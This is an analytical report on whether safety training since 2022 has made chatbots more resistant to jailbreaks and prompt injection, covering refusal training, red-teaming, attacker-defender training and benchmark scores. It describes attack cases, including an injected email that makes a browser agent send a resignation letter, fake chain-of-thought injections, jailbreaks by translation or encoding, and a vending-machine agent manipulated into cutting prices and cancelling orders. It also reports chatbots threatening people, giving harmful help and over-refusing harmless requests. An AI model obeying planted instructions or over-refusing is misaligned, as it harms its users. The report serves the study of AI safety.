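# Do safer chatbots since 2022 show that training can reduce the failures of language models?

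## What is claimed, and how chatbots are trained to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people instead of continuing what they type. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such systems to a mass public in November 2022. Within months, as Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* recounts, Microsoft's chatbot "Sydney" threatened to kill a philosophy professor, and Microsoft and OpenAI replied that language models needed better training.

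Developers have since done a great deal of that training. They teach chatbots to decline, or to answer safely, the requests they have ruled out (this is refusal training), and to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in the web pages and emails a chatbot reads. When testers find a way around this training, developers train the next version on what the testers found. The claim that training can reduce such failures is separate from the claim that it will keep doing so against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because a model can improve steadily on the attacks its developer knows and remain vulnerable to others.

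### Harmful help and planted instructions

One of the two failures at issue is harmful help given to a user. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the developer Anthropic, gives the example of a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. A model without refusal training recommends a made-up app. The corrected answer is that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information.

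The other failure is obedience to a third party. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override those the model should obey, and it is indirect when someone has planted it in a web page, email or file that the model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's Atlas browser, in which the chatbot can click and type for the user. OpenAI's attacking program put an email in a user's inbox that contained an instruction to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the chatbot came across the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

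Models have to learn different things to resist jailbreaks and planted instructions. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and wants an answer the developer is trying to prevent, so a model can in principle learn to recognise the forbidden subject. A planted instruction makes the user the victim and may ask for something that isn't forbidden, such as a letter of resignation, so the model has to keep track of whose instruction it is reading. Progress on one failure is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other.

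### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that training reduces these failures can mean any of the following:

- The plain-request claim: after training, a model less often gives forbidden help to someone who simply asks for it, without disguise.
- The known-attack claim: training reduces failures on jailbreaks and prompt injections that developers already have on file.
- The new-attack claim: training protects against attacks unlike those in the training data.

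Optimism is common among developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described each GPT release as more robust than the last, and predicted a cycle in which current models help make later ones safer. Jan Leike of Anthropic argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment, the wider problem of getting models to act as intended, increasingly looks solvable. He added that it is not yet solved, a remark quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

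On the other side, Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who heads the security firm Gray Swan AI, told the New York Times that "determined individuals can bypass [the safeguards], sometimes without significant effort," in an article The Indian Express carried in 2026. A position paper from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, compares safety training to a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch a particular attack but leave many similar ones open. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun asked for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning.

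The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, and mostly over the claim about new attacks. OpenAI's confidence is based mostly on how its models handle the kinds of attack it trains them to resist, and the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Davies, whose team has jailbroken every model it tested, still calls the progress real.

### From text predictor to chatbot

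Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the internet. Such a model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Eight months before ChatGPT was released, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three steps OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

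OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers of the kind they would want to see, and the researchers adjusted the model's parameters until it produced similar text. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model can score any answer, including the great majority that no person will ever read.

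The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

The training worked well enough that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, but it did not produce refusals. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. The training that made the model useful had also made it easier to misuse, and the researchers left refusal to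 later work.

Refusal training uses the same method with different ratings. Anthropic's earlier human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues tried to fix this while replacing the human ratings of harm with an AI's. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. The model answered, criticised its answer against one principle from a short written list, and rewrote it. After several rounds of this, the researchers trained a model on the final rewrites.

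That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human ratings of helpfulness to train a scoring model, which they used in a round of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of harm. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison did not favor models that simply avoided answering.

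Training makes a chatbot more likely to decline prompts that resemble the training prompts, but nobody installs a rule against helping with break-ins. How likely it is to decline a new prompt depends on how close the resemblance is. The New York Times article in The Indian Express describes a system that sees thousands of forbidden requests and learns from them to recognise others, but says the method is only partly effective. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks, says the method can fail because a user can translate a request, put it in code or spread it over several messages, and safety training may not have included that version.

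### Red-teaming and retraining

Developers try to find and close the gap. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail so that its developer can fix the failures. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that succeeded against it or its predecessors.

For Atlas, OpenAI built an attacking program that proposes a prompt injection, sends it to a simulator, reads a full trace of how the browser agent would reason and act, and revises the attack before committing to it. When the program finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, prioritizing the attacks that the current one fails to resist.

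By July 2026 OpenAI was training attacker and defender models together. The attacker, GPT‑Red, gets a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders get one for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT‑Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red to generate attacks for training its production model GPT‑5.6. An early version of GPT‑Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol.

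A fall like that supports the known-attack claim, but its implications for new attacks depend on how the tester chose the attacks. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks collected beforehand and not adjusted to the model under test. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to the model's replies or the defence in use. A held-out attack is one that the developer kept out of the training data to test generalisation, and the term also covers an attacker held out in the same way.

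Held-out tests differ in how far they depart from training. OpenAI tested its models on scenarios it had kept out of training, but the attacker was GPT‑Red, the same program that had supplied GPT‑5.6's training attacks. Good results on these tests are stronger evidence than good results on old attacks, but weaker than good results against an attacker not used in training.

### Counting successful attacks

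Most of the evidence is reported as an attack success rate. With one attempt allowed, this is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden answer or action. With k attempts allowed, it is usually the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that using one name for both measures obscures the switch from counting attempts to counting requests.

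Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts. An attacker who tries 15 times has a 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%, chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance. If training cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance over 15 attempts falls to about 1.5%, but 150 attempts bring it back to 14%. A patient attacker then needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a useful improvement but a smaller one than readers might expect from the headline figure.

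The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, and the share of requests that get through at least once is still 1% after 15 attempts at each. Success can also rise faster than the formula predicts if an attacker uses earlier failures to improve later attempts. The formula is therefore not a reliable way to convert one published rate into another.

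In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. With one answer per request, none counted as a failure. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests produced at least one answer that an AI grader judged specific and convincing enough to count. The 50% figure may be too high, because some outputs were incoherent and taking the worst of 100 answers gives the grader more chances to wrongly count one as a failure. Even so, a single refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do when asked again.

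Comparisons between attacks can also be misleading when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own attack but only one response for the rival.

The choice of grader matters as much. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by a test that only looked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% by the AI grader. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers had only translated the request back into English. A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which both models truly fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the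 answers from each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader overcounts failures on one model and undercounts them on the other.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of the plain-request claim compares one model before and after refusal training, with everything else held constant. Comparing a 2022 chatbot with a 2026 one cannot isolate the effect of that training, because size, training data and surrounding software have all changed. In particular, many products now have a filter, a separate classifier that blocks inputs or outputs and is not part of the chatbot's trained behaviour. Anthropic lists safety training alongside classifiers, access controls and monitoring as safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Davies credits recent gains to companies' targeted effort, by which he means both filters and extra training. A test with the filter on cannot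 separate their effects.

The same test also needs to check for over-refusal, which is when a chatbot refuses harmless requests, because a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect safety score. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, therefore pairs each prompt with a benign version. For prompt injection, the equivalent check is whether the agent still completes its user's task.

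To test the known-attack claim, researchers need to run a fixed set of attacks before and after retraining, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. Such a set is useful only for a short time, because once a developer has trained on its attacks, a further fall in their success rate may show only that the model has learned those particular attacks.

To test the claim about new attacks, someone other than the developer has to choose the attacks, and preferably keep changing them as the model resists. A single successful attack proves that the model isn't immune, which few developers claim, but it doesn't show whether training has made successful attacks rarer or harder. Testers therefore need to measure how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it works. Davies uses the time his team takes to break each model, which he concedes is a rough metric.

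## Experiments that compare models before and after safety training

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, two research teams compared models with and without human-feedback training. Their models are long out of date, but these comparisons control for more factors than most later ones.

### Human feedback in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning, so any difference in behaviour must come from the fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues gave both models prompts from a public dataset and scored the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic rater. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, but the advantage disappeared without that request. Human raters found the same pattern in answers to 1,729 prompts.

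Together with InstructGPT's greater toxicity when told to be biased, this suggests that the training made the model safer only if it was asked for something safe. A version trained only on example answers, without the later reinforcement learning, got the best toxicity ratings but the worst ratings for overall quality. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken answers.

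One of the truthfulness tests in the same paper contains many questions that its designers chose because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage against any successor. This problem also affects much newer results. To correct for it, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the remaining questions. InstructGPT was still clearly more truthful, although its lead shrank by a couple of percentage points.

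Training also seemed to carry over to inputs it had barely covered. InstructGPT often followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, though both were a tiny part of its training data. This is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't count successes.

Anthropic's first large red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), tested models against people who were trying to make them fail. It compared four kinds of model, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters: a plain language model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that wrote several answers from which a scoring program chose the best; and one trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

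The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of different types and sizes. Models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. A twentyfold increase in size made no difference to a plain model, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots have become safer merely by becoming bigger. Models trained with human feedback weren't necessarily the safest at every size, because another type could have been hard to break even when small.

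### Teaching a model whose instructions count

None of this training gave a model a reliable way to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the result to a computer on which every program runs with the full rights of the operating system, whoever wrote it. The paper proposes ranking instructions by source and training the model to obey the higher-ranking one when two conflict. In OpenAI's scheme, system instructions come first, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, and finally text from web pages and other tools.

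According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original instruction hierarchy had three levels. To train GPT-3.5 to follow it, researchers generated artificial conflicts between instructions and trained the model on them, first with example answers and then with human feedback. In a typical conflict from OpenAI's later training sets, a developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN and a user tries to extract it. Such an attempt by a user to override the developer's instructions is called a direct prompt injection.

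In 2024, OpenAI also published deliberative alignment, a method for models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's paper on GPT‑Red cites this work as an example of training a model by rewarding it for resisting attacks. The paper also identifies a weakness in this kind of training. The attacks come from a limited collection drawn from human testers, prompted models and real incidents, so a model can simply learn the patterns in that collection.

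GPT‑5.1 is a useful test of how far such training carries over. OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. It resisted only 5.2% of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, a class that an early version of GPT‑Red discovered. In these attacks, the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model processes an outsider's instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning.

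That figure is close to a worst case, because the test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in this method. It is still a clear failure on what was then a new kind of attack. Ranking instructions by source helps only if the model correctly identifies the source, and a fake chain of thought disguises it.

### Training the attacker and the defenders together

GPT‑Red is OpenAI's attempt to replace the limited collection of attacks with an attacker that keeps learning. Each round of its training starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a defender from a pool of models. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and gives GPT‑Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.

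GPT‑Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on what the defender did. When GPT‑Red finishes revising or runs out of time, the program inserts the final version into the task, and the defender continues from there. GPT‑Red receives a reward if the attack succeeds, unless the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.

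The defender has to resist the attack and still finish the user's task, since it could otherwise learn to abandon any task that involved a suspicious email. Jailbreak training uses a different score, which measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT‑Red learns to raise that score, and the defender learns to lower it by refusing or answering safely.

OpenAI ran a smaller controlled experiment to test whether the learning attacker makes a difference. It trained small GPT‑5-series defenders against either a fixed model that was only prompted to attack, a fixed model that could also try out its attacks on the defender, or an attacker that learned alongside the defender. It then tested the defenders on direct injections that were not used in training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

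This experiment is the best evidence from the GPT‑Red project that training causes the improvement, because it varied the attacker and not the defender's size or general ability. It is weaker evidence about truly different kinds of attack. OpenAI's own attackers produced five of the six sets in its suite of direct-injection tests, and the other came from players of an online game called Tensor Trust.

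When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. When it was trained against a varied pool of defenders, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked against one did not always work against the others.

OpenAI built the full GPT‑Red from GPT‑5.5 and used about as much computing power to train it as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. To test it, the company recreated scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, with GPT‑5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

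Some of that gap comes from GPT‑Red's ability to test its attacks on the target and revise them, rather than from its training. An ordinary GPT‑5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to produce an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test. OpenAI also cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red wouldn't consider. Still, the human results alone would have made GPT‑5.1 look far safer than it was.

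GPT‑Red also successfully attacked a system in real use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT‑Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What the attacks did for GPT‑5.6

For GPT‑5.6's reinforcement learning, the researchers ranked a set of GPT‑Red's prompt injections by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held one dataset from each area of use out of this training, along with the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model uses many tools to work on software.

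By the end of training, GPT‑5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in its best one. Training on weak attacks therefore gave it some protection against stronger ones, and against attacks in settings it hadn't trained on. This is evidence for a modest version of the new-attack claim. But in its worst test, nearly half of the attacks may still have succeeded, though OpenAI notes that errors in the tests can keep any model from a perfect score.

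The results OpenAI highlighted most look much better. GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections, and on under 10% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, down from over 95% for GPT‑5.1. The 0.05% figure is an average over all of GPT‑Red's attempts, including ineffective ones, while the strong held-out set contains only attacks that had already proved effective. OpenAI knew about the fake chain-of-thought attacks before it trained GPT‑5.6, so that result is relevant only to the claim about known attacks.

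The comparison between GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.6 also cannot isolate GPT‑Red's contribution, because OpenAI had been using weaker predecessors of GPT‑Red in training since GPT‑5.2 and the models differ in other ways.

OpenAI also ran GPT‑Red against each recent model in the competition scenarios. Its success rate per attempt fell with every release from GPT‑5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT‑5.6. GPT‑Red could adapt to each model, so a fixed list of attacks did not put the older models at a disadvantage, but GPT‑5.6 had trained on attacks from the same program. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT‑5.6 resisted all of them, including one case in which a person overruled the grader. However, the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to revise them against GPT‑5.6.

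OpenAI says GPT‑5.6 did no worse on its tests of general ability and over-refusal. This is consistent with a reward that depends on finishing the user's task.

### Jailbreaks from attackers kept out of training

GPT‑Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. OpenAI turned to jailbreaks with GPT‑6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the models without filters on these jailbreaks. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

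The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each model refused. GPT‑6 Sol is a cheaper model that OpenAI trained in the same way as Astra. Astra's scores cover both halves of the prompts together, so the last column gives the lowest score it could have had on the held-out half, assuming that all its failures fell there.

| Type of request | GPT‑5.5 Thinking | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra | Astra's minimum on the held-out half |
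|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Even on the least favourable assumption, Astra refused at least 83% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks from an attacker it had not trained against, and at least 89% of that attacker's jailbreaks in every other category. It therefore can't have done well merely by memorising patterns in the training attacker's jailbreaks.

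Other evidence also suggests that the training, rather than a general gain in ability, deserves credit. GPT‑5.6 Sol did little better than GPT‑5.5 overall, and worse on high-risk biology. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had strengthened the system around GPT‑5.6 Sol against cyber abuse, including its classifiers. For Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals, and the scores without filters rose sharply.

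A comparison of GPT‑6 Sol with GPT‑5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Sol was not clearly better at cybersecurity, yet it refused 79.8% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but greater cybersecurity ability doesn't explain the higher refusal rate.

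### How much of the gap comes from selection

The jump may be larger than the real improvement in safety, because OpenAI's attackers wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. The company says it expected low scores from GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol for that reason. Suppose two models each resist 90% of attacks, and their failures are random and independent. A tester who keeps only the attacks that beat the first model will score the first at 0% and the second at about 90%, although the two are equally safe.

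In OpenAI's trial with nine defenders, attacks written for one model didn't always work on another, which suggests that some of Astra's advantage on the jailbreak set comes from facing attacks written for its predecessors. The older models' scores on that set are an even poorer guide to ordinary use. On OpenAI's regular biology refusal test, GPT‑5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely and Astra 99.8%, a much smaller improvement than on the jailbreak set.

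Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT‑Red's training against models that GPT‑Red had not targeted, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT‑5 models as on later ones. These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but nobody had picked them to beat the older models. The check that Ouyang and colleagues made in 2022 would help here too. OpenAI could write jailbreaks against Astra and replay them on GPT‑5.6 Sol, or compare both models on prompts chosen without regard to either.

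A second jailbreak test in the Astra system card largely avoids the problem. Its attackers converse with the model being tested and adapt to its answers, so each model faces attacks tailored to it. The attackers get n attempts, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and calls them "quite different from the attackers used for training". Astra did better than earlier models.

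This test bears more directly on the claim about new attacks than OpenAI's other jailbreak tests of Astra. However, OpenAI designed the training, the attackers and the scoring. It derived the attackers from its own red-teaming exercises, so they may reflect the same assumptions about what a jailbreak looks like as the attackers used in training.

Over-refusal also complicates the comparison. OpenAI warns that GPT‑6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, may owe some of its high scores to refusing more requests of every kind. Astra doesn't seem to over-refuse much. It wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports fewer needless refusals in its wider tests.

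### Astra and prompt injection

After OpenAI continued to train Astra against GPT‑Red, Astra's average failure rate on single attempts at indirect prompt injection fell about eighteenfold in internal tests, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On direct injections, it scored 99.99% for resistance. These tests come from the GPT‑Red programme, so they mostly show how well Astra handles the kind of attacker it trained against. On attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had collected, however, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

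OpenAI also tested the agents it calls dots, which run on Astra, work in the background and read new email as it arrives. In 100 simulated runs, each dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by a version of GPT‑Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT‑Red revised a single email in response to what the dot did, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

Those attempts came in 100 chains, with each email building on the one before, so they weren't independent trials. Zero successes in 100 chains is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain. The test also measured the whole product, including a written policy on when dots should stop and ask the user. OpenAI had rewritten that policy after human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. Some attacks still worked when OpenAI launched dots. They usually required a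 lot of preparation and either a user who had given the agent very broad permission or advanced techniques that combined several channels. A test confined to email could not have covered those multi-channel techniques.

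## Developers' own scores on harmful requests, release by release

Most of the tests described so far involved people or programs trying to get around a model's training. Developers also test how a model responds to forbidden requests with little or no disguise, and they publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic issued at least three between July and September 2026. These tests bear most directly on the plain-request claim. Although new results come out with each release, they don't work well as a running record of progress.

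### Plain requests to Claude

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model on clearly harmful single messages in 16 areas of its usage policy and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The harmless response rate is the share of the model's responses that did not facilitate the harm. A model can pass by declining or by steering the user towards something safe. A separate set of prompts covers the same areas and languages with requests that sound sensitive but are fine to answer, and declining one counts as an over-refusal.

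The table gives results from the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic ran these tests without its production monitoring and without the standing instructions Claude gets on its consumer site, so the results come close to measuring trained behaviour alone. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are from that model's card, published in September 2026, and the rest are from the Opus 5 card, published in July.

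| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |

On harmful requests, the newer models do slightly worse than their predecessors. Opus 5 failed on 3.66%, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33%, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. These differences are larger than Anthropic's margins of error. Anthropic also reports the same API scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 in both cards, so the last row is probably on the same scale as the others. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a harmless rate slightly below Opus 5's.

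The decline is concentrated in a few subjects, mainly illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, disordered eating. Opus 5 sometimes gave users personal numerical targets in conversations about disordered eating. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively and that many of the answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use, so a public-health worker might consider some of them good.

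That explanation is incomplete, because targeted violence also contributed to Fable 5.1's lower score, and a harm-reduction case is harder to see there. But Claude's refusals did not weaken in every category. On single requests about child sexual exploitation and other child-safety matters, Opus 5 gave a harmless answer every time.

### Why the scores do not make one curve

In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Failures fell by more than half, and the comparison is reasonably fair because both scores appear in the same card. Putting the 2025 and 2026 figures on one graph makes the trend look even worse, with failures rising more than fourfold between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1.

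The graph would be misleading, because Anthropic kept changing its tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards, and later cards attribute changes in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". Claude may still have become worse at refusing plain requests between 2025 and 2026. To find out, Anthropic would have to run Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1 on the same prompts with the same grader.

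Fable 5's measured harmless rate on Anthropic's consumer site rose from 98.51% in Anthropic's July card to 99.54% in its September card, although the model had not changed. Its measured failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. The difference between the two measurements is about as large as the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the API.

Changing the mix of subjects can have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers safely 100% of the time on one subject and 90% on another. It scores 98% on a test with four prompts on the easy subject for every one on the hard subject, and 95% on a test split evenly between them. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who saw 98% in one system card and 95% in the next would think the model had deteriorated.

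Policies also change, and they can differ between users of the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when it has flagged the user as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18. The same answer about a dangerous online challenge might therefore be acceptable for one user and a failure for another. The percentage a model scores on "harmful requests" depends on which rules the tester applied.

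OpenAI has had to replace its tests for another reason. Its older models did so well on the original set, which it calls the Standard evaluations, that their scores left little room for improvement. A test with this problem is called saturated. Developers can't use it to tell a good model from a slightly better one, and a score near 100% may mean only that the prompts were easy. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test for some property, either its developer should accept that the model has the property or the tests weren't good enough.

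OpenAI's replacement, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet answer ideally. It tests the model without the surrounding filters and other safeguards, and checks whether the model's answers and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. The one decline it mentions, on image tests involving hate, was not statistically significant.

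OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. A model that failed on one in ten of them would not necessarily fail in one in ten ChatGPT conversations, because the test leaves out the vast majority of conversations, which pose no difficulty. Anthropic's percentages have the same limitation, since its harmful set contains only harmful requests. Estimating how often users get forbidden help would also require knowing how often they ask for it and how they phrase their requests.

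OpenAI also advises against comparing Astra's scores with those in earlier cards, so GPT-4's 2023 results can't be used to measure a trend up to Astra. The comparisons within the Astra card are more reliable because OpenAI re-ran its older models on the current tests. However, they share the selection bias of its jailbreak set, since OpenAI built the test around earlier models' weak answers.

### The other error rate

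The rate of harmful help means little without the rate of over-refusal, since lowering one tends to raise the other. If a model gave each request a suspicion score and refused anything above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off would reduce harmful help but turn away more innocent users. Nobody sets such a number by hand in a modern chatbot, but rewarding caution more or less heavily during training has a similar effect. A developer can improve either rate this way without making the model any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

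Claude Sonnet 5's improvement on harmful requests may come partly from greater caution. According to Anthropic, it refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 errs in the other direction. Among the models Anthropic compared on coding and computer-use tasks, it helped most often with harmless or dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often.

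Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on 61 requests for prohibited cyber work, such as writing malware, and 61 for permitted security work, such as testing a website for weaknesses, running each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Making a model more or less willing to refuse cannot by itself improve both rates, so Haiku 5.5 must be better at separating the two kinds of request. Because the newer model is also more capable in general, the comparison doesn't show whether refusal training or that wider gain in ability is responsible.

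These figures also suggest that plain refusal is less dependable when a model is acting as an agent than when it is only answering questions. Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 88.5% of the prohibited coding requests, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. In another test, Anthropic gave models control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks, including covert surveillance and abuse at scale. Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5% of them and Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%, which means Opus 5.5 went along with about a fifth. Both of Mythos 5.1's scores are six or seven points below the 94.67% that the same underlying model scored in the chat test. The tests use different prompts, so the scores are not precisely comparable, but the chat scores alone would not lead a reader to expect a current model to go along with so many harmful computer tasks.

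### From refusal to safe completion

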